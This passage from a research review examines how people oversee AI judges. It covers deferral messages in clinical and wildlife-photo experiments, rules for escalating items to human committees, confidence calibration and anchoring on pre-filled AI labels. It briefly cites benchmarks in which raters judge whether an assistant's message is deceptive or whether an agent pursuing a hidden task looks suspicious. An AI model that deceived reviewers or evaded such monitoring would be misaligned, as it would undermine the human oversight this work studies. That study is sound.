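Nearly all the withheld predictions were wrong, so when a patient had the condition, the model had usually scored it as unlikely. Clinicians who saw that misleading score missed 41% of needed treatments, and those who saw only "the model defers to you" missed 42%, so for these patients the neutral message was about as harmful as a wrong prediction.

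### Why clinicians missed more treatments

Jabbour and colleagues suggest three possible reasons. One is that clinicians may have taken a deferral to mean that the condition was absent, despite the check beforehand. This would explain why they missed more diagnoses and made fewer false ones (21%, compared with 28% without AI), although the drop in false diagnoses was not statistically significant. It explains the treatment results less well, because clinicians gave unneeded treatments as often as they did without AI.

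The scores on the screen may also have drawn attention away from the missing one. Suppose a patient has both heart failure and pneumonia, and the model gives a high score for heart failure but defers on pneumonia. The clinician already has one good explanation for the symptoms and may not look hard for another. Psychologists call this availability bias, the tendency to judge something more likely when it comes to mind easily.

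The researchers also point out that deferral made cases seem harder. On a scale from 1 to 4, clinicians' average difficulty rating was 1.17 without AI, 1.20 with all predictions and 1.27 with deferrals. Cases that seem harder might push clinicians from quick, intuitive judgments to slower analysis, which some research associates with more diagnostic errors. But the change in the ratings is small, and slower thinking doesn't explain why clinicians would miss treatments without also giving more unneeded ones. This explanation is also nearly the opposite of the one for the Serengeti result, which was that extra thought helped.

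The experiment can't separate these explanations because no group had predictions withheld without being told. Leaving out a score without explanation, while showing scores for the cases before and after it, might have had the same effect. If so, the wording of the message would hardly matter.

Another problem is that clinicians always assessed the patients without AI first, so tiredness or impatience later in the survey could account for some of the increase in missed treatments. The comparison between the two AI groups is more reliable because the researchers assigned clinicians to them at random. In that comparison, withholding wrong predictions greatly reduced unneeded treatments and made no difference to missed treatments.

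Clinicians also made better use of the predictions they could see. On the 107 cases where the model was mostly right, treatment accuracy was 76% without AI, 81% when clinicians saw every prediction and 83% when the model deferred on the other 28 cases. Including those 28, overall treatment accuracy was roughly 73%, 75% and 77%. Deferral therefore gave the best overall result despite the missed treatments, but it benefited from a nearly perfect rule for choosing which predictions to hide.

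Whether it is worth using depends on how much harm each kind of error does. A patient who doesn't get antibiotics for pneumonia may deteriorate quickly, while unneeded antibiotics usually do less harm. A hospital that looked only at the number of correct decisions could adopt a system that made its most dangerous errors more common.

### Differences between groups of clinicians

About a quarter of the clinicians were physician assistants or nurse practitioners, who train for less time than physicians. Wrong predictions seemed to affect them more. Their treatment accuracy fell from 66% without AI to 48% with wrong predictions, but was 61% when the model deferred. Physicians' accuracy fell from 62% to 52%, and was only 54% when the model deferred.

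Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians with less training may be less confident in their own judgment, or more used to accepting someone else's diagnosis because they normally work under a physician's supervision. That would fit the finding that people conform more when they are unsure. But missed treatments rose by about 10 points in both groups when the model deferred, so shorter training did not account for the increase.

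Previous use of AI may matter more. Missed treatments rose from 30% without AI to 43% with deferral among clinicians who had never used an AI tool in their practice, but only from 35% to 37% among those who had. Experience with such tools might teach people not to infer anything from a missing score, and the researchers suggest that formal training could have a similar effect. The clinicians who had used AI were also older and more likely to be physicians, so age or profession could also explain the difference.

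These comparisons are exploratory. The researchers didn't recruit enough people to test differences between subgroups, and they report no significance tests for them. The estimates are also very uncertain. For the physician assistants and nurse practitioners, the 95% confidence interval for missed treatments runs from 18% to 47% without AI and from 27% to 57% with deferral. The results are useful for deciding what to test next, but they aren't strong enough evidence for an operator to choose reviewers by.

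### Why the same message had different effects

The Serengeti task has one question, so when the AI defers, the reviewer has no AI opinion to consider and has to look at the photograph. In the hospital task, the AI could defer on one condition while giving its opinion on two others, so a reviewer might draw conclusions from which score was missing and what the other two were.

AI judges often score a response on several qualities too. Suppose a judge gives a chatbot's answer high scores for accuracy and tone but defers on safety. A reviewer who sees the two high scores may expect the answer to be safe as well. The operator could hide both scores and the deferral until the reviewer has rated safety, though neither experiment tested this.

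The kind of reviewer may also matter. People with a few minutes of training might not give every photograph their full attention, so a hint that one is difficult could make them look again. Clinicians may already examine each case carefully and have less to gain. There is little evidence for this. Two experts on the Serengeti photographs took the same survey, and both did better when they knew the AI had deferred, but two people are too few to draw conclusions about experts.

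*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) found that people's view of their own expertise changes how they respond to an AI that sometimes withholds advice. The study gave 455 people eight decisions about personal finance. The AI advised one group on every decision. It told the other group that it would give advice only when this was likely to help, then withheld advice on two of the first six decisions. Both groups received advice on the last two.

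Among the 115 people who rated their financial skills highest, 38.2% accepted the later advice if the AI had always given advice, and 53.3% if it had sometimes withheld it. Among the others, the rates were 73.4% and 68.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. The contrast between the two groups was statistically significant (p = 0.016). People who considered themselves experts also found the task less mentally tiring when the AI sometimes withheld advice, which may have made them more willing to consider the advice it did give.

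The AI in this experiment withheld advice at random, and its advice was always sound, so the results don't show how accurate people are on the cases an uncertain AI passes to them. They do suggest that deferring on some items can change how reviewers treat the AI's opinions on others. The clinicians were more accurate on cases where they saw the model's prediction when it deferred on other cases (83% instead of 81%). That is consistent with this effect, but the difference is too small to offer much support.

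In another experiment, the message made no detectable difference. Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 196 people to sort distorted pictures into 16 categories, such as airplanes and bears. One group knew that an AI was choosing which pictures to pass to them. Another group labeled pictures chosen in the same way, but believed it was an ordinary labeling task. The first group was right on 84.5% of pictures and the second on 83.7%.

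People did much better on these pictures than a third group, which was right on 67.1% of a random selection. The AI used a form of learning to defer, which gave people the pictures where it predicted they would do better than the AI. The AI would have been right on only 60% of those pictures. A deferral rule like this can therefore make the escalated items easier for people than the full set.

If the three groups were about the same size, the difference of 0.8 points has a margin of error of about 4 points either way, so a gain as large as the 3.5 points in the Serengeti experiment is still possible. The message may also have had less effect because the AI had deferred everything people had to label. It couldn't draw their attention to particular pictures, as it could when only half the photographs carried it.

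The mix of items can affect reviewers even if they know nothing about the AI. In Pesenti and colleagues' study, lopsided queues of galaxies lowered accuracy even though everyone had the same instructions. The researchers suggest warning reviewers that one answer may be much more common than the other among deferred items, but they haven't tested this. The warning might stop people from doubting a long run of identical answers, but it could also encourage them to give the common answer without looking.

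The contrast between photographs and patients may also be smaller than it appears, because the Serengeti results don't separate missed animals from false sightings. Half the photographs contained animals, so if a message made people less willing to report an animal, the increase in missed animals could offset the drop in false sightings and leave accuracy unchanged. Similarly, the clinicians' diagnostic accuracy was 63% without AI and 62% with deferral, even though they missed more conditions and made fewer false diagnoses with deferral.

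An operator can check for such a shift by randomly splitting reviewers into two groups, giving both the same escalated items, and telling only one group that the AI deferred. If a sample of the items has trustworthy reference labels, the operator can compare how often each group misses a fault and how often it reports one that isn't there.

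## Eight oversight tasks where people and models were compared

Each experiment so far covered a single kind of task. Shi and colleagues compared people and models on 3,957 items from eight datasets, which they chose because the tasks resemble overseeing AI systems. In one, raters decide whether an AI assistant's message is deceptive, and in another they decide whether a household robot should refuse an instruction.

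The researchers recruited 416 people through Prolific and collected 35,613 judgments. Each item received three judgments without AI help and three with each of two kinds of help. The most common answer in each set of three counted as the committee's answer. Two models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, answered each item five times, and again the most common answer counted.

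Without help, the committees were right on 62.5% of the items and Sonnet on 65.3%. The committee alone was right on 12.7% of items, and Sonnet alone on 15.5%. Someone who always picked the right answer when either had it would therefore be right on 78.0%, which we call the perfect-choice ceiling.

The researchers used 794 items to fit rules for choosing between the two answers and tested the rules on the other 3,163. The table shows accuracy on the test items. The last column is for a simple rule that takes the people's answer if the three people agreed with each other more than Sonnet's five attempts did, and Sonnet's answer otherwise.

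| Dataset and task | Committee | Sonnet | Perfect choice | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CulturalBench: mark answers to questions about cultures as true or false | 71.0% | 72.8% | 83.7% | 74.2% |
| SafeAgentBench: should a household robot do this task? | 84.7% | 78.3% | 88.3% | 79.3% |
| Attune: which of two chatbot replies did the user prefer? | 46.1% | 53.4% | 70.4% | 52.4% |
| Liar's Bench: is the assistant's last message deceptive? | 46.9% | 46.6% | 61.5% | 48.0% |
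| FACTS: answer a factual question using web search | 80.4% | 81.2% | 91.2% | 85.8% |
| BBEH-Safety: solve a reasoning puzzle | 39.9% | 49.2% | 60.5% | 47.5% |
| SHADE-Arena: is this AI agent's behavior suspicious? | about 61% | 68.9% | 84.9% | 69.8% |
| Difference Awareness: bias and fairness questions from laws and medical sources | 37.9% | 84.5% | 91.4% | 79.3% |
| All test items | 64.6% | 67.0% | 79.1% | 67.9% |

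The ceiling is this far above both sources partly because the researchers looked for hard datasets. They required a screening model to score below 70% and rejected some datasets on which it scored about 96%. On datasets that easy, even perfect human review could add only about 4 points, so the 78.0% doesn't indicate how much a typical pipeline could gain.

### How much of the ceiling is luck

The accuracy of a perfect choice between the person and the model also includes lucky guesses. If both flip coins on yes-or-no questions, at least one will be right 75% of the time, but no rule could predict which one. On Attune, where raters choose between two replies, the committee and Sonnet were each right about half the time, and the ceiling was 70.4%. Similarly, both sources were right about 47% of the time on yes-or-no questions in Liar's Bench.

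These two datasets contain about a third of the test items that only the committee got right (roughly 125 of 380). Some of those answers reflect real insight. In one part of Liar's Bench, an AI trading agent reports to its manager after receiving an insider tip. Sonnet wrongly called 31 honest reports deceptive when people judged them correctly, and the reverse happened only twice. But other correct answers were probably lucky guesses, which would put part of the ceiling out of reach for any method. Having a second committee answer the same items would help show how much, because most lucky guesses would not repeat.

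Human committees corrected more of Sonnet's mistakes than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets, although they were slightly less accurate overall than either model. On the test items, always picking the better of Sonnet's and the committee's answers would give 79.1% accuracy, compared with 74.9% for Sonnet and Gemini. The two models tended to fail on the same items. Their results had a correlation of 0.60, compared with about 0.41 between people and models. This is an argument for escalating to people even when another model would be more accurate on average.

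### Why the choosing rules gained so little

Shi and colleagues tried three kinds of rule for choosing between human and model answers. One took the answer with the higher confidence, one used the human answer when the model's confidence fell below a threshold, and one predicted from both confidence scores how likely each source was to be right. They tested these rules with several ways of measuring and adjusting confidence, both models, and people with and without help, for a total of 260 configurations across the datasets. Even when they picked the rule that did best on the test items in each configuration, the average result was 0.3 percentage points below that of the human or model alone, whichever was better.

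The simple rule in the table beat Sonnet by 0.9 points over all the test items, but that compares it with using Sonnet for every task. An operator with one task could use whichever source is better for it. The rule did worse than the better source on four of the eight datasets, and was about 0.7 points worse when averaged over the datasets. On SafeAgentBench, the rule reached 79.3%, while always using the committee would have given 84.7%.

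Much of the loss on SafeAgentBench came from Sonnet's confident mistakes. When people correctly refused an unsafe task and Sonnet accepted it in all five attempts, the rule kept Sonnet's answer, even if all three people agreed. This lost 39 corrections. Some fitted rules rarely or never chose the human answer. With Gemini, the threshold rule chose it on 54 of 3,163 items and gained 15 corrections. The rule that predicted both sources' accuracy always chose Gemini's answer and missed all 418 available corrections.

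The researchers also used Qwen3.5-9B, a small model with public weights, to test methods that read a model's internal activity or retrain it to estimate its own accuracy. None consistently beat the better of Qwen and the committee. One method, which learned from past cases which source to choose, sent 95.8% of the questions to people. That was reasonable for a weak model, but it differed little from sending people every question.

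### Calibrated confidence can still be useless for escalation

Even if a judge's confidence scores are well calibrated, they may not separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

Suppose two judges each get 750 of 1,000 items right. The first reports 75% confidence on every item. The second reports 95% on half of them, where it gets 475 right, and 55% on the other half, where it gets 275 right. Both are perfectly calibrated. If the second judge escalates its 500 least confident items, reviewers see 225 of its 250 errors. The first judge's confidence is the same on every item, so it can't be used to choose which ones to escalate, and 500 items chosen at random would contain only about 125 of its errors.

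The usual measure of this ability is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as how often you would win a bet that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. Counting a tie as half a win, as *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) does, gives the first judge an AUROC of 0.5, no better than a coin flip, and the second about 0.77.

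In the experiment with eight datasets, AUROC was 0.73 for Sonnet's stated confidence and 0.68 for Gemini's. Agreement among the three people was an even weaker sign that the committee was right, with an AUROC of 0.64. The two models' values are ordinary for models. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) reports that most results for realistic factual questions lie between 0.70 and 0.85.

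They also simulated the effect of such AUROC values. Their simulated model was well calibrated, had an AUROC of 0.71 and was wrong on 25% of questions. For only 5% of the answers it gave to be wrong, it had to withhold 52% of its right answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, it would have to withhold about 28%. An escalation pipeline would send all those right answers to reviewers.

Recalibration doesn't fix a poor ranking, because it changes the confidence values but mostly leaves their order alone. It can also look more successful than it is when researchers combine several tasks. Shi and colleagues reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy to between 4 and 9 percentage points across their datasets, but it stayed between 14 and 18 points within single datasets, which is the gap an operator with one task would see.

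Xu and colleagues found an extreme case with GPT-5-mini, where human review added only 0.4 points. They tried 39 ways of measuring or adjusting the model's confidence on three deception-detection datasets. AUROC was close to 0.50 for all of them, meaning the scores carried almost no information about which answers were wrong. After recalibration, one score was off by only about 5 percentage points on average, so an operator who checked calibration alone might have trusted it.

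### Model uncertainty and human advantage

Even a score that identified every mistake would not show which mistakes people can correct. The table groups the 952 test items from Xu and colleagues' study by who was right.

| Who was right | Share of items | GPT-5-mini's average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 41.0% | 0.81 |
| Only the model | 27.9% | 0.77 |
| Only people | 8.9% | 0.65 |
| Neither | 22.2% | 0.52 |

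The model was least confident on items that both it and people got wrong. A confidence threshold low enough to keep the model's correct answers out of review therefore mostly selects items on which review makes no difference. The best threshold, chosen with knowledge of the answers, would have sent people only 9 of the 85 items that only people got right. The model's average confidence on the other 76 was 0.70, close to its average on items that only it got right. This threshold would have raised accuracy from 68.9% for the model alone to 69.5%, whereas sending people exactly those 85 items would have raised it to 77.8%.

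Whether people do better than a model on items the model is unsure about also depends on the task. Shi and colleagues looked at items on which at most three of Sonnet's five answers agreed. On CulturalBench, the committee alone was right on 33 of these items and Sonnet alone on 17. On BBEH-Safety, the committee alone was right on 11 and Sonnet alone on 17. Escalating these items to the committee would gain 16 correct answers on CulturalBench and lose 6 on BBEH-Safety. The BBEH-Safety difference could be due to chance (a sign test gives p = 0.34, against 0.03 for CulturalBench), but the contrast was the same on items where Gemini's answers were split.

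Learning to defer also involves predicting when people will be right, which appears to be difficult. Shi and colleagues trained a version of Qwen to predict whether a person would answer an item correctly, and it reached an AUROC of only 0.61.

*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) proves that a system generally can't make the best choice for every item if the person relies on information unavailable to the system, a limit that better training can't remove.

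For example, suppose a judge is right on 75% of a group of items that all look alike to the system. A reviewer is right on 95% of the half that concern products they have used and 45% of the other half. The reviewer's average is 70%, so the system does best by escalating none of the items. If it could tell which products the reviewer had used, it could escalate only those items and raise accuracy from 75% to 85%. Asking reviewers which items they know something about might help, though people's confidence in their own answers is often miscalibrated too.

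### Which tasks left people an advantage

Xu and colleagues read the items on which people and GPT-5-mini disagreed to see whether the type of task could guide the choice between them. In a set of factual questions, all 12 items that only people got right needed a single search, such as finding the oldest film produced by Catherine Deneuve. The model did better on questions that linked several facts, such as who won the presidential election in the year Nancy Pelosi was born.

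The deception datasets made up 19% of the test items but 33% of those that only people got right. People did relatively well when the warning signs were familiar from everyday life, as with social manipulation or common fraud. The model did better on technical threats and on checking whether each step followed the instructions. On the other tasks, people tended to succeed when intuition or familiar knowledge was enough, while the model tended to succeed when the task required a detail from a long text, a complicated calculation or an obscure fact.

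These patterns rest on small numbers, with only 5 to 14 human-only successes in each dataset outside fact-finding and the two main deception sets. The raters were also members of the public, so they had little chance on graduate-level science questions where specialists might have corrected the model. Raters could use AI tools as long as they didn't rely on them exclusively, so some of the "human" answers may have come partly from another model.

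SHADE-Arena had the largest gap between the model and a perfect choice, at 21.9 points, but people were right on only 42.2% of its test items and the model on 57.8%. About two thirds of the transcripts are labelled "deceptive", so answering "suspicious" every time would have beaten both. The labels are also questionable, because they record whether the agent completed its hidden task. An agent that tried and failed is counted as honest, so a rater who noticed the attempt is marked wrong.

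To test whether the patterns carry over to new tasks, Shi and colleagues turned them into instructions for GPT-5.4-mini, which read each question and decided whether a committee or the model itself should answer it. Across the eight datasets, following these decisions was 1.1 points less accurate on average than always using the model, a difference that could be due to chance. Accuracy rose 4.6 points on Liar's Bench and fell 6.9 on CulturalBench. When the researchers added worked examples to the instructions, 20 of 54 logic puzzles switched between the committee and the model, because GPT-5.4-mini described the same puzzle as a mechanical procedure in one version and as formal reasoning in the other.

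Patterns specific to one dataset were much stronger. Raters on CulturalBench can mark more than one answer as true, but 93% of the questions have exactly one true answer. When Sonnet marked several answers as true, only the committee was right on 96 questions and only Sonnet on 23. When Sonnet marked exactly one, those counts were 20 and 133. Sending people only the questions where Sonnet marked several answers as true would have raised accuracy by about 6 points, compared with 1.4 for the simple agreement rule. The same pattern held for Gemini. Telling the models that most questions have a single true answer might have achieved much of this gain without any reviewers.

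SafeAgentBench has a similar pattern. On tasks that specified the objects and actions, people hardly ever improved on Sonnet's answer when it refused a task. If they had reviewed only the tasks Sonnet accepted, they would have corrected 48 errors by refusing unsafe tasks and introduced 15 by refusing safe ones. With Gemini, the same policy would have corrected 20 errors and introduced 14, so an operator can't assume that a rule found for one model will work as well for another.

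The researchers found these patterns after seeing the answers, so some would probably weaken on new items. Still, the patterns suggest that an operator could learn more by having people label a sample from the pipeline's own task and looking at what the judge's mistakes have in common than by refining a general confidence score.

### AI help reduced the number of corrections

The experiment gave raters two kinds of help, both meant to make their answers more useful. With candidate answers, raters saw Sonnet's three most likely answers in random order, each with a short reason but no confidence score. With delegated subtasks, Gemini split the question into smaller ones, answered those it was confident about and left the rest to the rater.

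The table compares committees with and without help on all 3,957 items. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the reported results.

| | Committee accuracy where the model was wrong | Where the model was right | Overall | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Compared with Sonnet** | | | | |
| No help | 36.7% | about 76% | 62.5% | 78.0% |
| Candidate answers | 20.6% | about 84% | 61.7% | about 72% |
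| **Compared with Gemini** | | | | |
| No help | 36.2% | about 78% | 62.5% | 76.6% |
| Delegated subtasks | 21.8% | about 89% | 64.5% | about 71% |

Delegated subtasks raised the committees' overall accuracy by 2 points but lowered the ceiling by about 5 points. Committees copied more of Gemini's right answers, which a pipeline could have used without the committees, and corrected far fewer of its mistakes. With candidate answers, they corrected about 280 of Sonnet's mistakes instead of about 500.

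Offering alternatives did little to prevent this. When Sonnet's most likely answer was wrong but another candidate was right, raters who picked one of the candidates chose the right one only 11% of the time on Liar's Bench and 16% on Attune. They couldn't see which candidate Sonnet ranked first, so they weren't following its ranking. The reasons given for the wrong answer may have been more convincing.

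Delegation also left people with little to do. On CulturalBench, Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks, and in 86.5% of sessions it left none blank. When it did leave gaps, the parts it had filled in could mislead people. One question asked for a Danish film director born 24 years after a certain Danish singer and 60 years after a certain Danish producer. Three raters received different pre-filled facts about who the singer and producer might be, and arrived at three different wrong directors. Gemini's final answer, which they didn't see, was correct.

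Xu and colleagues had earlier tested a version with two candidate answers and found no such loss. On the model's mistakes, individual raters were right 19.3% of the time without help and 24.6% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Xu and colleagues used only the items on which GPT-5-mini was least confident, where raters were so rarely right without help that their accuracy could not fall much. Shi and colleagues included the model's confident mistakes, which people without help corrected more often. Even on the low-confidence items, raters adopted one of the model's suggestions 61% of the time when the model was wrong.

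Some of the harm remained when a rule later chose between the person's answer and the model's. People who worked with delegated subtasks reported higher confidence, so the rule chose their answers more often. The combined answers were 0.5 points less accurate than when the rule combined answers from unaided people and the model, though the difference was not statistically significant. Shi and colleagues suggest instead asking people for their own answer first, or showing them evidence without a verdict, which had helped inexperienced reviewers in *Human-AI Complementarity*.

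The comparison between the groups is weaker evidence than a randomized experiment because Shi and colleagues recruited people for each kind of help in separate studies and have no record of random assignment. Some groups were also very small. Eleven people made all the unaided judgments on SafeAgentBench, about 175 each, and 13 made those on Difference Awareness, where both kinds of help appeared to raise accuracy by more than 30 points. A few unusually good or careless raters could change such results considerably.

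On FACTS and CulturalBench, the models could search the web when they answered alone, but not when they helped people. Candidate answers lowered committee accuracy on FACTS by 26.3 points, perhaps mainly because the models produced them without searching.

However, differences between the groups of raters can't easily explain the loss of corrections. A weaker group would probably have done worse on all items, but the committees with either kind of help did worse only where the model was wrong and did better where it was right.

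## When the AI's label is already filled in

Many review tools show the AI's label and ask the reviewer to accept or change it, which researchers call pre-annotation. Most experiments on it include many items that an AI judge would not have escalated, so their accuracy figures don't predict how accurate reviewers would be on escalated items. But the experiments also show that a proposed label changes people's answers, and this applies to escalated items too. The effect may be stronger there, because people follow an AI more readily when they are unsure.

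### Checking emissions figures

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people in the United States to check greenhouse gas figures. Each screen showed a table from a company report and a figure presented as an AI's reading of it, such as 533 tonnes of indirect emissions in 2020. People marked the figure as correct or incorrect. The researchers had written these figures themselves, and experts had already worked out the right ones.

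Everyone saw the same ten tables. The researchers used the first three to create a good or bad first impression and measured performance on the other seven, where four of the suggested figures were wrong. They varied three things at random.

| What the researchers varied | Effect on the last seven tables |
|---|---|
| Whether people who rejected a figure had to enter the right one | With this extra step, people caught fewer wrong figures and also rejected fewer right ones |
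| Whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong | No clear effect |
| Whether the most accurate 10% of people earned a bonus of £0.75 | No clear effect |

The extra step made rejecting a figure more work than accepting it. Accuracy was 68% with the step and 66% without it (p = 0.028), but there was no difference in a regression that controlled for people's characteristics. The step therefore did no overall harm here, but it could in a pipeline where missing an error is worse than raising a false alarm. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group decide whether each label is right and another supply the corrections.

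Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered a survey about AI and automation. Those with less favorable views caught more wrong figures and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct ones.

But this test favored skeptical reviewers because four of the seven figures were wrong. Someone who rejected every figure would have scored 57%, and someone who accepted every figure 43%. If a judge is right on 60% of the yes-or-no items it escalates, rejecting all its labels would score 40% and accepting them all 60%, so skeptical reviewers might lose their advantage.

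How well reviewers did also depended on the kind of mistake. They caught 82% of misspelled numbers and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of mistakes that they had to apply one of the written rules to see. On another table, the AI's figure was right, but reviewers had to know two ways to count emissions from purchased electricity to recognize this, and only 21% answered correctly. Cases like these last two are probably more common among escalated items than in a random sample. The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so we can't tell how many of the reviewers' mistakes came from the AI's figure and how many from the difficulty of the table.

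In this experiment, people spent an average of 55 seconds on a table whether they got it right or wrong, so operators may not be able to spot careless approvals by their speed.

### Labels that move toward the AI's

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested AI suggestions on subjective tasks, with 350 annotators and 7,000 annotations. In the main task, crowdworkers read 200 excerpts from conversations about health and vaccines in New York and chose which of 20 themes applied to each. Five people labeled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it. One group worked without help. The others saw a model's choices as a plain list, as a list that named AI as the source, or as answers already highlighted on the form.

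People took 66 to 79 seconds per excerpt with GPT-4's suggestions and 54 seconds without them, perhaps partly because they also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were. With the suggestions, they felt more confident and said they understood the task better, but their results on hidden comprehension questions did not change significantly.

Their labels changed a great deal. The table's last two rows give F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high when a model finds most of the reference themes and adds few others. For those rows, people saw a plain list of the same model's suggestions.

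| | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's themes that at least three of five people chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's themes that all five people chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's F1, with people's labels as the reference | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1's F1, with people's labels as the reference | 0.44 | 0.79 |

GPT-4's own labels were the same in both columns. Its F1 rose because the reference had moved toward it.

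Some of this change may be an improvement, since a list can remind people of themes they would have overlooked. For example, the theme "basing decisions on data" went from 4 excerpts to 19. Schroeder and colleagues had no expert reference to check whether the extra 15 excerpts belonged. Even if those excerpts did belong, labels that people chose after seeing GPT-4's answers are poor evidence of how good those answers were.

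Reviewers can agree with the AI judge more often while their labels get worse. Suppose the judge is right on 60% of the yes-or-no items it escalates, reviewers working alone are right on 70%, and their errors are independent. A reviewer and the judge then agree on 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 54% of items. If each reviewer instead copies the judge's label on a random half of the items, agreement rises to 77%, but the reviewers' accuracy falls to 65%.

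| | Reviewers work alone | Reviewers copy half the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' accuracy | 70% | 65% |
| Agreement between a reviewer and the judge | 54% | 77% |
| Agreement between two reviewers | 58% | 66.5% |

Both kinds of agreement go up, and accuracy goes down. If the operator then uses the reviewers' labels as the reference, the judge appears to be right on 77% of these items instead of 60%. Copying also halves the benefit of review, from 10 percentage points on the escalated items to 5. In general, if reviewers copy a share c of the labels regardless of the item, their advantage over the judge shrinks from h − j to

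(1 − c)(h − j).

If reviewers would have done better than the AI judge on their own, copying its filled-in labels can't make the final labels worse than the judge's. Review can still do harm if reviewers mostly copy the labels they would otherwise have corrected.

### Each parser wins on its own corrected output

Grammar researchers encountered this problem long before language models. In *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016) tested it with parsers, programs that work out a sentence's grammatical structure. They took 360 sentences from essays by learners of English and built three sets of reference labels. For one set, a trained student labeled each sentence from scratch and a second student corrected the result. For the other two, a student corrected the output of a parser, Turbo for one set and RBG for the other. The students didn't know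 whether the labels they were correcting came from a person or a program.

The table shows how often each parser attached a word to the right part of the sentence and named the relation correctly.

| How the students made the reference | Turbo's accuracy | RBG's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting a person's labels | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| Correcting Turbo's labels | 89.2% | 84.9% |
| Correcting RBG's labels | 84.4% | 87.9% |

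The two parsers scored about equally against the human reference, but each was clearly ahead when the labels were its own output corrected by students. A comparison of two AI judges could be misleading in the same way if the labels were one judge's output corrected by reviewers. Each parser also scored higher against the other's corrected output than against the human reference, because the parsers shared some tendencies that differed from people's.

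The students didn't know where the labels came from, so they were anchoring on the labels rather than trusting a machine. In Schroeder and colleagues' study, the suggestions also had a strong effect with or without a note that they came from AI, so hiding a label's source is unlikely to solve the problem.

Berzak and colleagues also had another student compare the references wherever they differed, without telling the student which was which. The student preferred the human-based label in 57% to 64% of cases. The comparison slightly favors the human-based labels, because two people had worked on them and only one on each of the others.

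When a student had approved a parser's label that the other parser disagreed with, the comparison favored the human-based label 74% to 85% of the time. When both parsers had given the approved label, this fell to between 52% and 58%. Berzak and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, having people review labels on which several parsers agree and annotate the rest from scratch. In a pipeline that escalates disagreements between two AI judges, the equivalent would be to hide both verdicts from the reviewer.

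Pre-filled labels also affect how often annotators agree with each other. Berzak and colleagues cite a 1993 study of the Penn Treebank, a large collection of grammatically labeled text, in which annotators agreed on the word class of 92.8% of words when working from scratch and 96.5% when correcting a program's output. Some of that increase could come from fewer careless mistakes, but some could come from both annotators accepting the same mistakes from the program, and we can't tell from the agreement rate how much each contributed.

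### Changing a vote after reading GPT-4's reasons

An AI's verdict can also change an answer that someone has already given. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), 58 people, mostly graduate students, voted for the better of two chatbot answers. If their vote differed from GPT-4's, they then saw GPT-4's reasoning. They found the reasoning reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%.

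The paper takes this as a sign that GPT-4 may help people make better judgments. That is possible, but this procedure could only raise agreement with GPT-4, since people who already agreed with it never saw an argument for the other side. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with 85% of human votes. If people changed 34% of the remaining votes, agreement would reach about 90% whether or not the new votes were better. A fairer test would also show some people a counterargument when GPT-4 agreed with them.

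Dietz, in *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*, calls uncritical approval of an AI's labels the "Rubber-Stamp Effect" and warns that it can spread. Developers often give reviewers' corrections back to the judge as examples. If a reviewer has approved one of the judge's mistakes, the judge gets it back as a human-approved example. The judge may then repeat the mistake with more confidence, which makes escalation less likely the next time.

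Dietz also sees problems with blind labeling, which prevents anchoring but leaves people to apply a complicated rubric to long answers without support. They often change their criteria as they go. Dietz proposes that people instead list the information a good answer needs, and that an AI look for it in each response. In the delivery example, a reviewer would list the addresses outside the three-day zone, and the judge would check every answer against that list. This could reduce repetitive reading, though the judge could still match facts to answers incorrectly.

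### Results from hundreds of experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input.

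When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, scoring 0.46 higher than people alone, but when the AI was better, the combination scored 0.54 lower than the AI alone. One experiment used the same interface for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. People alone were right on 55% of fake hotel reviews and 81% of bird pictures, and with the AI's help they reached 69% and 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task also know better when to trust the AI.

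Showing reviewers the judge's verdict can make them less accurate even when they are better than the judge on the escalated items. Practised reviewers in the Google DeepMind experiment were already much more accurate than the judge on those items, but a display with its verdict and confidence still lowered their accuracy.

More recent AI has not changed the overall pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents in *AutoAnalysis* to collect 1,955 results on generative AI from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53. In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, the combination did 0.35 worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, which is closer to escalation than having both work on every item. That finding is exploratory, and the researchers checked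 only small samples of the agents' work by hand.

Crowdworkers may also be easier to influence than experts. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four used experts on tasks that matched their own work. Among the nine, the studies with experts on realistic tasks found much weaker effects. This is a simple count of a few studies, but it is a reason not to apply crowdworker figures directly to experts.

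### Answering before seeing the AI's label

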